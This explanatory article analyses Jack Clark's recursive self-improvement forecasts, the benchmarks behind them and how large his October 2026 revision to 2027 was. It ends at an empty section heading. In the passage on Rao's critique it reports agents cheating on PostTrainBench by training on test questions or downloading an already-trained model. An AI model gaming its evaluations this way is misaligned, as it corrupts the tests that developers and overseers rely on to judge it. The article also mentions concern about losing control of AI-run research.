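# Jack Clark's October 2026 shift of his self-improvement forecast from 2028 to 2027

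## Who Jack Clark is and what he was forecasting

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In May 2026 he forecast that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would probably exist by the end of 2028. On 12 October 2026, in issue 476 of his newsletter *Import AI*, he wrote that he now thought 2027 was more likely than 2028.

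Clark began his career as a reporter, covering AI and cloud computing for Bloomberg, according to Axios (2024). ITU, a United Nations agency, also lists The Register and BusinessWeek in its biography, *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. He then became policy director of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later helped found Anthropic, where he ran policy until March 2026. That month he became Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit and took charge of its new Anthropic Institute. Anthropic said at the launch that the Institute brings together the teams that test the limits of its models and study their effects on society and the economy, and that it is meant to report information that only the builders of such systems have. The May forecast was Clark's first major act in the job. He told TIME (*Jack Clark*, 2026) that he wanted policymakers to see the evidence and start considering policies outside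 their usual range.

Clark has access to information that outsiders lack, but he also has a stake in a company that gains when people believe AI is about to become very powerful. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he tends to ignore this kind of statement from AI labs because they are also raising money and trying to influence policy, but he made a partial exception for Clark because of the newsletter.

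*Import AI* covers AI research for more than 100,000 readers a week. A normal issue has a handful of news items, followed by a very short science fiction story. Each item summarises a paper or a product, and most end with a passage headed "Why this matters", where Clark gives his own opinion. In issue 480, for example, he ends an item about a sensor glove from Meta by speculating that a rogue AI might pay people to wear one. Clark's May forecast had filled a whole issue, but he announced the change in a paragraph and one further sentence in the "Why this matters" passage of an item on TasteVal, a new benchmark of research judgment.

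### Recursive self-improvement and its neighbours

Clark's forecast concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. Today, a company's researchers and engineers decide what to try, write the code, run experiments, read the results, and train and test the new model. This work is called AI research and development (AI R&D). With RSI, someone could instead give the company's Model A a single instruction to make a better version of itself. Model A would pick the ideas, write the code, run the experiments, train Model B and check that B is better. Since B would also be better at AI research, it could repeat the process to produce Model C. Clark explained his forecast to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in nearly these terms, adding that the system would do all of this "completely autonomously".

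Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Clark wrote with his colleague Marina Favaro, defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". A model that could build one successor on its own would meet this definition, even if no longer chain of models followed and its company kept people in charge of every training run. Clark didn't define "full RSI" when he used the term in October, but the natural reading is also an AI able to develop its own successor with no human involved.

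This is a much stronger claim than saying that AI speeds up AI researchers, which it already does. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain because lines of code measure quantity. At a July 2025 workshop on the subject held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a successful researcher said that AI could do well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours, though he chose the tasks himself (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Builds AI*).

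Toner and colleagues use "full automation" for the case in which AI systems drive the entire research process, doing the work of research scientists as well as engineers. That work includes forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting odd results, and deciding which ideas deserve scarce computing time. Skill at these tasks is called research taste, and in June 2026 Anthropic still considered people better at it than AI.

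The gap between mostly automated and fully automated research is wider than it sounds. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows why. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays at human speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does nine-tenths of the work 100 times faster, the whole job speeds up only about nine times, because the human tenth now takes up nearly all of the time. If AI does the last tenth at that speed too, the whole job becomes 100 times faster. These numbers are only an illustration, because real research does not run as one sequence of steps. But the effect has appeared in practice at Anthropic, where human review of code became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

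The computer scientist I. J. Good used the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1964 for what he thought would follow the first machine smarter than people. Full automation might or might not lead to one. Each improvement to AI tends to make the next one harder to find, so the outcome depends on whether better AI researchers arrive faster than the problems get harder. Clark has taken the possibility seriously for some time. In *Import AI 406*, he relayed an argument from the research group Forethought that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns (Clark, 2025). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that once AI matches the top human experts at AI research, his median expectation is four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. At the Georgetown workshop, the participants with strong views were split between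 those who expected rapid progress to very advanced AI and those who expected an early plateau.

Clark's forecast is about full automation, which could happen without an explosion, for example if a shortage of computing power held the automated researchers to a familiar pace. Press accounts blur this distinction. TIME described RSI as a runaway form of development that accelerates without human involvement, which makes the explosion part of the definition. Scientific American erred in the other direction, describing systems that build their successors "with little human input", which falls short of full automation. By the arithmetic above, the difference between little human input and none could account for most of the speed-up.

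### Benchmarks, and how to read a date

Much of the evidence for such forecasts comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models with each other or with people. In SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, a model receives the code of a real software project and a real bug report, and has to fix the bug. The fix counts if it passes the project's own tests. When models score close to 100%, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart, and they call it saturated. The models of most interest are frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date.

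The dates need some care as well. A forecast that something will happen "by the end of" 2028 covers 2028 and every year before it. A forecast that it will happen "in" 2028 covers that year alone. An imaginary forecaster might hold these views:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in that year | 5% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 45% |
| Probability by the end of that year | 5% | 35% | 45% | 55% | |

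Her most likely year is 2027, because she gives it more probability than any other single year. Her median year, when the running total passes 50%, is 2029. She could truthfully call either one "her forecast". Clark's own numbers have already been confused in this way. In May he gave "a 2027 probability" of 30%, which The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reported as 30 percent "by 2027", which could even mean before 2027 begins.

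### The forecast of March 2025

Clark had made a bigger forecast a year earlier, in March 2025, when Politico asked him for an underrated big idea. He answered, in the passage that Willison quotes, that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. He said it would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in intellectual ability, use all the interfaces a person uses, reason by itself over complex tasks for long periods, and act in the physical world through drones or robots.

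This was Anthropic's position as well as Clark's personal opinion. On 6 March 2025, the company sent the White House recommendations for an AI action plan (Anthropic, 2025). Its public announcement of them gave the same dates and described systems with Nobel-level ability "across most disciplines", including biology. The company's confidence is less clear, because the announcement used the words "we expect", while the submission stated only that such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027.

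Powerful AI is a broader threshold than RSI. A model might do every part of AI research and still be a mediocre biologist, in which case it would meet the definition of RSI but not that of powerful AI. The reverse is hard to imagine, because an AI that is at Nobel level in most fields, including computer science, and can work alone for weeks should be able to do AI research.

Greenblatt centred his criticism on that inference in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is a looser term for AI that matches people in all areas.) He took powerful AI to mean at least AI that could fully or very nearly automate AI R&D. He proposed counting the forecast as wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI plainly could do neither that nor most other remote research and office work. He put the chance of powerful AI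 by early 2027 at around 6%.

Working backwards, he reckoned that for powerful AI to finish training in March 2027, AI would have to automate all of research engineering by December 2026 and all of AI R&D by about February 2027. He compared this schedule with measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If METR's trend continued to the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at tasks of about 16 hours, or two working days, which is far short of replacing every engineer in the company. He also expected the many remaining skills that are hard to automate to delay the last stage, and he thought that even making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

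Greenblatt saw some merit in one reply, which was that AI had barely been able to do software engineering on its own 18 months earlier, so the trend might be too short to rely on. Later evidence supported this. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, a level Greenblatt had forecast for December, more than half a year later. By then he had already nearly doubled his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written that spring. The faster progress doesn't refute his objection to early 2027, though, because he also based it on the gap between doing long coding tasks and doing all of research, and the date he set for judging the forecast hasn't arrived.

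If Greenblatt read "powerful AI" correctly, the March 2025 forecast already implied fully automated AI research by early 2027. In that case, Clark's May 2026 forecast was later than the March 2025 one, and his October sentence moved the date closer to early 2027 again.

The statements that the following sections examine are these:

- 4 May 2026: Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives a probability of 60% or more for AI R&D with no human involved by the end of 2028.
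- The same week: Clark repeats the forecast to Axios as "more likely than not".
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself*, and Clark says in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that AI progress is going to speed up in the coming years.
- 12 October 2026: Clark, in issue 476 of *Import AI*, moves full RSI from 2028 to 2027.

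## The May 2026 forecast and its evidence

Clark published his forecast on 4 May 2026, in an issue of *Import AI* about the automation of AI research. He saw a "likely chance (60%+)" of AI R&D with no human involved by the end of 2028. By this he meant "an AI system powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end of the essay, he put the probability at about 60% and worded the event slightly differently: "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself".

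The second wording is easier to satisfy, because training is only part of building. A model that used its developer's existing code and methods to train a somewhat larger version of itself would have trained a successor without designing one. The definition that Anthropic published a month later requires both.

Clark said that, if pushed for a number, he would put the probability for 2027 at 30%, and he didn't expect the event in 2026. He kept the 2027 probability low because he thought research needs some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. He also said that if 2028 ends without such a system, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something to get past it.

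Clark expected a weaker demonstration to come first. He thought that within a year or two someone could show a model training its successor from start to finish, "certainly" as a proof of concept with a model behind the frontier. He expected this to be harder with frontier models, because they cost far more and many people work extremely hard on each one. A proof of concept with a weaker model would therefore support his forecast but not fulfill it.

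### Why most of the work seemed within reach

Clark's argument comes down to three premises:

1. Most AI research is engineering, and very little of it is invention.
2. AI can already do most of that engineering, or soon will.
3. AI systems can join the separate tasks into one continuous process, with no person passing the work from one step to the next.

He added that OpenAI, Anthropic and several start-ups were openly trying to automate AI research, with hundreds of billions of dollars behind them, so he expected some progress.

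Clark has no measurement of how much research is engineering, so he relies on Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. He says the field usually advances when researchers take a system that works, give it more data or computing power, fix what breaks, and scale it up again. Much of the remaining work is repeating an experiment with different settings, which a program can also choose. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's frontier models.

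Soon afterwards, Clark reported a related experiment in *Import AI 457*. The company Prime Intellect entered two coding agents, one running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, in an existing contest to train a small language model to a target level of performance in as few training steps as possible. Contestants may change only the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model during training), its schedule, the model's starting values and a few other settings. Both agents beat the human baseline and set new records in every session. But they struggled to come up with their own ideas and needed records set by people to keep improving. They also kept adding components and rarely tested whether they could remove one.

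Clark took this as support for his view that perhaps the majority of AI research is basic engineering. The small size of the runs is a reason for some caution. The agents made about 10,000 runs using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, or about 1.4 chip-hours per run. When runs are that small, an agent can try thousands of ideas without knowing in advance which are promising. No company can run 10,000 full-size frontier experiments, so choosing the right ones matters much more at that scale. The researcher Herbie Bradley made a similar distinction, telling his readers to expect AI to take over the work of junior research scientists, The Decoder reported, but not research taste or the ability to put together a coherent long-term agenda.

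### Checking the measures

Clark made the case for AI's engineering skill by listing benchmarks. He granted that each one has flaws and asked readers to judge the overall trend. These are his main figures:

| Measure | What the AI has to do | Starting figure | Latest figure in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix real bugs in real software projects | About 2% (Claude 2, late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
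| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | About 21.5% (GPT-4o, September 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Compete offline in 75 machine-learning contests | 16.9% (o1, October 2024) | 64.4% (Gemini 3, February 2026) |
| METR's time horizon | Complete long tasks, succeeding half the time | About 30 seconds (GPT-3.5, 2022) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) |
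| PostTrainBench | Train small models to do better on set tests | None | 25% to 28% (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, April 2026), against 51% for human-made versions |
| Anthropic's training-speed test | Make a small training program run faster | 2.9 times faster (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 52 times faster (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| Kernel design | Write code that runs AI operations efficiently on a chip | None | None |

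SWE-bench and CORE-Bench could no longer measure progress by the time Clark wrote, and one of CORE-Bench's creators had declared it solved. Neither test requires much judgment about what to work on. In CORE-Bench, the agent installs the software behind a published paper, runs the paper's code and finds the answers in the output, without deciding whether the experiment was worth doing. MLE-Bench, which OpenAI built from contests on the website Kaggle, left more room for improvement. It is also more open-ended, because the agent has to build a whole machine-learning system for each contest. The score is the share of contests in which the agent would have won a medal.

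PostTrainBench comes closest to the event Clark is forecasting, because the agent has to improve another model. Each run pairs one of four small open models, of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with one of seven tests, and the agent trains the model for that test. The human scores come from versions tuned by the models' own developers. Clark wrote that the agents achieve about half the uplift that people do, but his figures support a slightly weaker claim. The agents' score of 28% is a little over half of the developers' 51%, but uplift means the gain over the original model. If the original scored 10%, the agents would have gained 18 points and the people 41, so the agents' uplift would be 44% of the human one. The comparison also favors the agents in one respect, since they trained each model for a single test while the developers were making general-purpose models.

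The 52-fold speed-up sounds the most dramatic, especially since a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Anthropic later warned against reading much into the size of the speed-up. The size depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and real training runs would speed up far less. The figure is still useful for comparing models with each other and with people.

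Kernel design is the writing of low-level code that determines how efficiently a chip runs operations such as multiplying matrices. Clark had no trend to cite for it because no benchmark had become popular enough, so he listed individual projects, including Meta's use of language models to write kernels for its own infrastructure and attempts to write them for Huawei's chips. He also pointed out that kernel design suits AI unusually well, because a computer can easily check whether a kernel works and how fast it is.

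METR's time horizons are the strongest support for the idea that AI can join the parts together. The increase from 30 seconds to 12 hours is 1,440-fold, or about ten and a half doublings. In its June essay, Anthropic says the horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, down from every seven. Its examples are three of its own models, which reached four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Those figures alone would suggest a slowdown, from doubling about every 2.7 months in the first year to every four months in the second. The choice of starting point explains this. By Clark's figures, GPT-4 had already reached four minutes in 2023, so Anthropic's series begins with a model no better than one from the year before.

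Clark also cited Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, who thought it was not unreasonable to expect horizons of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. If horizons doubled every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's release in early February, they would reach a little under 80 hours by then. The 12-hour figure was already out of date by June, since METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. METR added that this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks.

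Clark's other evidence that AI can join the parts together is that AI agents can now manage other agents. In products such as Claude Code, one agent can assign work to several others, which may act as critics, editors or engineers. This shows that such teams are possible, but Clark had no test of how well one could run an entire model-development project.

Clark's conclusion here goes further than his data. He wrote that AI systems "can be trusted" to work alone on tasks that would take a person tens of hours. But the longest time horizon he cited was about 12 hours, and the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. Few people would let an engineer who failed that often work unsupervised. Anthropic says the trend looks the same at 80% reliability, but the horizon is shorter at any given date. Clark's figures are good evidence that AI is getting better at this work very quickly, but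 much weaker evidence that it could already do the work unsupervised.

### Public evidence and Anthropic's own

Clark wrote that his reasoning came "primarily" from public information, meaning research papers and the products AI companies release. He didn't explain the choice, but it let readers check the figures themselves and kept Anthropic's secrets out of the argument.

Clark's forecast was partly an insider's estimate. Anthropic ran the training-speed test itself, and Clark also drew on conversations with people at frontier labs, most of whom he said now code entirely through AI. In *Import AI 458*, he describes returning from paternity leave in late February to find that some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and were managing AI agents all day. That would have been hard to set aside when choosing between 40% and 60%. He presumably would not have published the forecast if Anthropic's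 private data had shown its research stalling, so the number may reflect private evidence that outsiders had no way to check, as well as the papers he cites.

On 4 June, Clark and Favaro made some of this private evidence public in *When AI builds itself*. Clark told Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast that his return from leave had inspired it, according to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

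On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, an upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to a single obscure setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. The success rate is weaker evidence than the example because another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

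Engineering was never the most doubtful part of Clark's argument. The essay has two results that bear more directly on research.

In the first, published in April, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. Clark had expressed the same reservation about scale in May.

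The other result concerns how well Claude chooses the next step in research. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. The improvement between the two models is more useful than the percentages themselves, which overstate Claude's judgment relative to people's because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

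The essay is also more cautious than Clark's newsletter. It gives no year or probability. It describes three possible futures: AI progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people keep setting its direction, or AI builds its own successors. Favaro and Clark wrote that the evidence suggests "we're likely heading into" the second, and called full self-improvement plausible. This is consistent with a 60% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, since mostly automated research could come first. But someone who read only the June essay would not guess that Clark thought full automation by then was more likely than not.

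### Rao's case for less than 10%

Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, read the same evidence and put the probability by 2028 at less than 10%. In *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?* (2026), Rao accepts that AI is already speeding up AI research, that agents may soon write most of the labs' code, and that self-improvement without people is possible by 2036. He disputes the step from doing many parts of the job to doing all of it. Somebody has to choose research directions, divide up scarce computing power, select the training data, work out why a huge training run is failing, and decide whether an ambiguous result means anything. Much of this work depends on unwritten experience, and Clark's benchmarks test little of it.

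Rao countered Clark's benchmarks with newer, harder ones. In ProgramBench, models have to write entire programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, and at the time no model had fully completed any task. Models also did poorly on CL-bench, which tests whether they can learn from the kind of messy, fragmentary information a new employee has to absorb. In PostTrainBench, some agents had cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a model someone else had already trained.

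Low scores on new tests are weak evidence about 2028 on their own. Clark noted in his essay that all his benchmarks once had similarly low scores, and that AI got dramatically better at them within "a few months or at most a year". He slightly overstated the speed, since CORE-Bench took 15 months to go from about 21% to solved, and SWE-bench took around two and a half years. At that pace, a test on which models scored close to zero in May 2026 would be solved between August 2027 and late 2028, which would meet Clark's deadline with little time to spare.

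The cheating is harder to dismiss, because it affects the tests themselves. Rao argues that small errors compound when AI works in a loop. A model misreads one experiment, bases the next on it, and ends up with a successor that scores better but is worse. Clark had applied the same arithmetic to safety, noting that if a method for keeping AI well behaved works 99.9% of the time, the chance that it never fails is 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. Research teams keep errors from compounding by catching them along the way. AI agents could in principle do the same, but they would need reliable tests, and an agent that games its tests makes them unreliable. Rao's point is strong, and Clark cites no benchmark in the May essay that rebuts it.

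Two of Rao's other arguments are weaker against this forecast. He says that shortages of chips, memory and electricity will slow the cycle, and that people will continue to decide which risks are acceptable. Both are probably right, but a shortage of chips limits how fast one model can follow another, not whether a model could build the next one if it had the chips. Clark made that condition explicit on *Odd Lots*, where he described the event as an AI building itself "entirely autonomously, given compute". A company could also keep people in charge of every decision even if its model could build the next one without them.

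That last possibility makes the argument hard to settle. A commenter on Rao's post asked how outsiders would ever know that one Claude model could create the next, since Anthropic is not going to let it try. Clark's wording, "could plausibly", leaves this open. Unless a company runs the experiment, Clark and Rao could both still think they were right at the end of 2028.

Rao remained unconvinced after Anthropic released its internal data. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes him as expecting "a longer journey than Anthropic expects". In the same article, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, points to shortages of data and computing power.

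### How Clark restated the forecast

Between May and September, Clark's description of the event changed more than his date did. He told Axios on 7 May that it was "more likely than not" by the end of 2028, which means only a probability above 50%. The event he described to Axios was in one way more demanding than the one in the essay, because the AI had to make a *better* version of itself, not just a successor.

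In a lecture at Oxford on 20 May, Clark gave two dates. He said that an AI able to develop its own successor could arrive "within the next two years, and possibly sooner", which would mean by May 2028. Later, he showed a timeline of predictions that had AI systems designing their own successors in December 2028. The dates are compatible because the first is when he thought it could happen and the second is when he expected it. An audience member wrote in *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* that Clark, five months before moving his forecast to 2027, was already calling the December date conservative by some people's standards.

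On 4 June, the day the Anthropic essay came out, Clark told BBC *Newsnight* that Claude would run entirely on code it had written itself within two years, according to *AI needs a 'brake pedal' says Anthropic co-founder* (2026), an article from the British charity CARE. This is a much weaker claim than his self-improvement forecast, because Claude could write every line of Anthropic's code while people still chose all the ideas and judged all the results. CARE also reported that Claude "already runs on code 80% of which the system wrote itself", which doesn't match Anthropic's own figure. That figure covers new code going into the company's codebase, whereas Claude works mostly through numbers set during training, rather than code anyone wrote. The interview drew more attention for Clark's complaint, quoted by The Journal, that the AI industry has a gas pedal and no brake.

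In an *Odd Lots* episode recorded on 17 June, Clark distinguished two meanings of recursive self-improvement that press coverage had conflated. One is an AI company getting compounding returns from its own tools, which he said was "clearly happening now". The other is an AI building itself with no people involved, which he said had not happened. He also said that nobody could really measure yet whether AI was capable of original insight.

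His other appearances focused more on the consequences. At an Aspen Institute event in June, Semafor reported, he talked about how chatbots could make people think harder. Inskeep and Al-Waheidi's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) draws on his September conversation with NPR about what companies should do to reduce the risks. At a live event in New York, the hosts of Wisdom of Crowds summarised his view, saying that self-improvement might arrive this decade and that "he'll name 2028 if pressed".

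## What the October sentence says and how large the change was

Clark (2026) gave his new forecast in the third item of *Import AI 476*. "I now think it's more likely we'll see full RSI become possible in 2027," he wrote, "whereas before I thought it was more likely in 2028." He gave no probability for either year.

A short argument leads up to the sentence. Clark recalled that in his May essay he had treated creativity as a key variable in how fast AI could learn to improve itself. He quoted his own line that AI had not yet shown creativity in a major way, and then described what had happened since. AI had advanced tremendously at "creative-seeming" breakthroughs in mathematics, and TasteVal gave "some signs" that it was getting better at AI research. (He dated the quoted line to the beginning of the year, although the essay came out on 4 May.)

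In May, Clark had used that line to explain why he didn't expect the event in 2027. His October argument is therefore that the main obstacle to 2027 has weakened, so the date should come forward. The argument doesn't show how far he moved his forecast, because that depends on what he meant by "full", "become possible" and "more likely".

### What would count as full RSI

"Full" means that people do none of the work. It doesn't require AI to match people at everything. The same issue opens with a benchmark of visual common sense, with questions such as whether a pictured bookcase has room for more books. People scored about 93% and the best AI about 54%. A model could get many of those questions wrong and still run an AI laboratory.

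The word "full" matters because Clark thought some self-improvement was already visible. Two issues later, he used the heading "What RSI looks like" for an item about Mirendil, a start-up that works on automating AI research. One Mirendil researcher had trained a large language model from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of computing. Clark thought that a year earlier the same job would have taken a team of ten or more people. But a person was still in charge of the project, and Mirendil wrote that it didn't think it had reached fully autonomous self-improvement.

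Anthropic's June essay, by Clark and Marina Favaro, uses "full recursive self-improvement" only for the future in which AI systems begin building their own successors. Mirendil's project belongs to the future in which people still set the direction. If Clark used the phrase in the same way four months later, he was forecasting the same event in October as in May, one with no people involved.

"Become possible" is also consistent with Clark's wording in May, when he wrote that a system "could plausibly" build its successor. Both phrases describe an ability, so either forecast could come true without a company using that ability.

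Clark would probably prefer that companies didn't use full RSI freely. Five days after the newsletter came out, he gave a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok, and he printed the text in the next issue. He said that some kinds of science, such as biology and AI research, should not be left to AI unattended. Companies like Anthropic would have to decide how much oversight to apply to research done by AI, he said, "because otherwise we could lose control of the technology". He thought this would probably need rules as well. His forecast would still be right if full RSI became possible in 2027 and every company followed his advice by keeping its researchers in charge.

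Unlike May's wording, the October sentence doesn't specify a frontier model. Clark probably still meant one, because he contrasts the new date with an earlier forecast of 2028, and the forecast he had published for 2028 was about frontier models. In May, he had also expected that someone might show a weaker model training its successor "within a year or two", which means between May 2027 and May 2028. If such a demonstration counted as full RSI, he would already have been forecasting full RSI for roughly 2027, and the October sentence would report almost no change.

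### More likely than what?

The natural reading of "more likely" is that Clark was comparing 2027 with 2028, because he went on to say that he had previously thought the event "more likely in 2028". But he didn't state the comparison, and two other readings are possible. He could have meant "more likely than not", as he had told Axios in May about the event happening by the end of 2028, though in October he dropped "than not". He could also have meant that 2027 was more likely than he used to think, in which case a rise from 30% to 31% would be enough.

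Clark might have moved either his most likely year or his median year, and the size of the change depends heavily on which he moved.

Suppose that in May Clark gave 2026 a probability of 3%, that his 30% for 2027 covered everything up to the end of that year, and that his figure for the end of 2028 was exactly 60%. That leaves 27% for 2027 alone and 30% for 2028 alone. The table shows these May probabilities and three sets of October probabilities that would fit his sentence. Only the 30% and the 60% in the May row are Clark's own numbers.

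| | In 2026 | In 2027 | In 2028 | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3% | 27% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| October, if 2027 only just overtook 2028 | 3% | 29% | 28% | 32% | 60% |
| October, if the median moved to 2027 and the total stayed the same | 3% | 47% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| October, if the median moved to 2027 and the total rose | 3% | 47% | 28% | 50% | 78% |

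If only the most likely year changed, Clark's forecast needed to change very little. Moving two percentage points of probability from 2028 to 2027 would make 2027 the most likely year and raise the chance of full RSI by the end of 2027 from 30% to 32%.

A change in the median year is a much bigger step, because the chance of full RSI by the end of 2027 has to rise from 30% to at least 50%. The odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) then rise from 0.43 to at least 1, a factor of at least 2.3. By Bayes' rule, what Clark learned between May and October would have to be at least 2.3 times as likely if full RSI is coming by the end of 2027 as it would be otherwise. For the smaller change, the factor is only 1.1.

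A factor of 2.3 is fairly modest, and five months of surprising results could supply it if they are informative about AI research. Even impressive mathematical proofs would contribute a factor of 1, and so would not change the forecast, if they were equally likely whether or not AI could soon run a laboratory.

The last two rows of the table give different probabilities that full RSI will be possible by the end of 2028, and Clark's sentence is consistent with both. If he only moved probability from 2028 to 2027, the figure stays at 60%. If the evidence also made him more confident that full RSI will arrive at all, the figure rises, and multiplying his May odds by the same factor of 2.3 gives 78%.

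Read literally, Clark's words fit a change in the most likely year better, because he compares one year with another and never mentions an even chance. But there is a good argument for the larger change. On the May numbers above, 2028 is only three points ahead of 2027, and "I thought it was more likely in 2028" is an odd way to describe a near tie. If his 30% was for 2027 alone, the two years were even closer, and 2027 might already have been ahead. The phrase works well as a description of the median, since the running total was 30% at the end of 2027 and 60% a year later. His use of "expect" in May also supports this reading, because he used it for the event happening by the end of 2028, at 60%, but not for 2027, at 30%. If he now expects it in 2027 in that sense, he puts the probability above 50%.

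His reasoning also suggests a change of more than two points. Two points would be a very small response to the weakening of the main obstacle, and few people would announce a new date because of it. But this is an inference about what Clark probably thinks. Anyone who quotes him as giving full RSI a better than even chance by the end of 2027 is adding a number he didn't publish.

Clark also didn't say when in 2027 he expects full RSI. In issue 478, he predicts that by the end of 2027 models will have nearly solved ProgramBench, the test in which they rebuild entire programs. An AI that could do all the work of a frontier laboratory could presumably rebuild ordinary software too. So if he expects ProgramBench to remain unsolved for most of 2027, he probably expects full RSI late in the year, and a delay of a few months would put it back in 2028.

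Clark also did not bring forward his end-of-2028 deadline for deciding whether the current approach to AI is fundamentally deficient. If 2027 passes without full RSI, that would count against his new date but would not commit him to concluding that the approach is deficient.

### How the news changed the claim

Three days after the newsletter, the Indian news outlet Patrika published a short report in Hindi, *रिकर्सिव सेल्फ-इम्प्रूवमेंट* (2026), whose title means "recursive self-improvement". According to the report, Clark now estimates that AI could become able to improve itself without human help by 2027, a year earlier than his previous estimate of 2028.

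Saying that Clark's forecast moved by a full year goes beyond what he wrote. If the whole forecast had moved twelve months earlier, the 30% he had given for the end of 2027 would now apply to the end of 2026, which was less than twelve weeks away, and he gave no sign of believing that. His median year could also change from 2028 to 2027 with a shift of less than twelve months. If the 30 points for 2028 were spread evenly over that year, his running total in May would have passed 50% around the end of August 2028, so the median would need to move eight months to reach the last day of 2027. And if 2027 only just overtook 2028 as the most likely year, the median would move by less than a month.

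Patrika made a larger change to the evidence. It wrote that Claude Opus 5.5, the Anthropic model that did best on TasteVal, had reportedly performed at the level of 24 human scientists for a thirtieth of their cost. In Clark's account, 24 is the number of experts who supplied the human scores for the whole benchmark, with at least two on each of its eight tasks. The model beat that baseline, but it didn't match the output of 24 scientists working together, which would be a far more dramatic result. The cost comparison is with the experts' average cost per attempt, not the price of a team.

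The report was otherwise careful. It made clear that Clark was forecasting an ability, and it described self-improvement as still only a possibility. Its "could" is even weaker than Clark's "more likely". The exaggeration came from the comparisons, which are the parts readers tend to remember.

The IMF lecture could also have caused confusion, because Clark announced there that the singularity had begun. People often use that word for the moment when AI starts to improve itself out of human control. Clark defined it in issue 480 as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. By that definition, the singularity could begin while people still ran every AI laboratory. About self-improvement, he said in the lecture only that AI "is contributing to its own development". He also said the world was in the early stages of the singularity, but a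 Chinese profile published the next day, 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), opens by stating without qualification that the singularity has arrived. A reader who saw both the forecast and the singularity story that week could easily have concluded that the event forecast on Monday for 2027 had already happened by Saturday.

### What Clark knows and what he stands to gain

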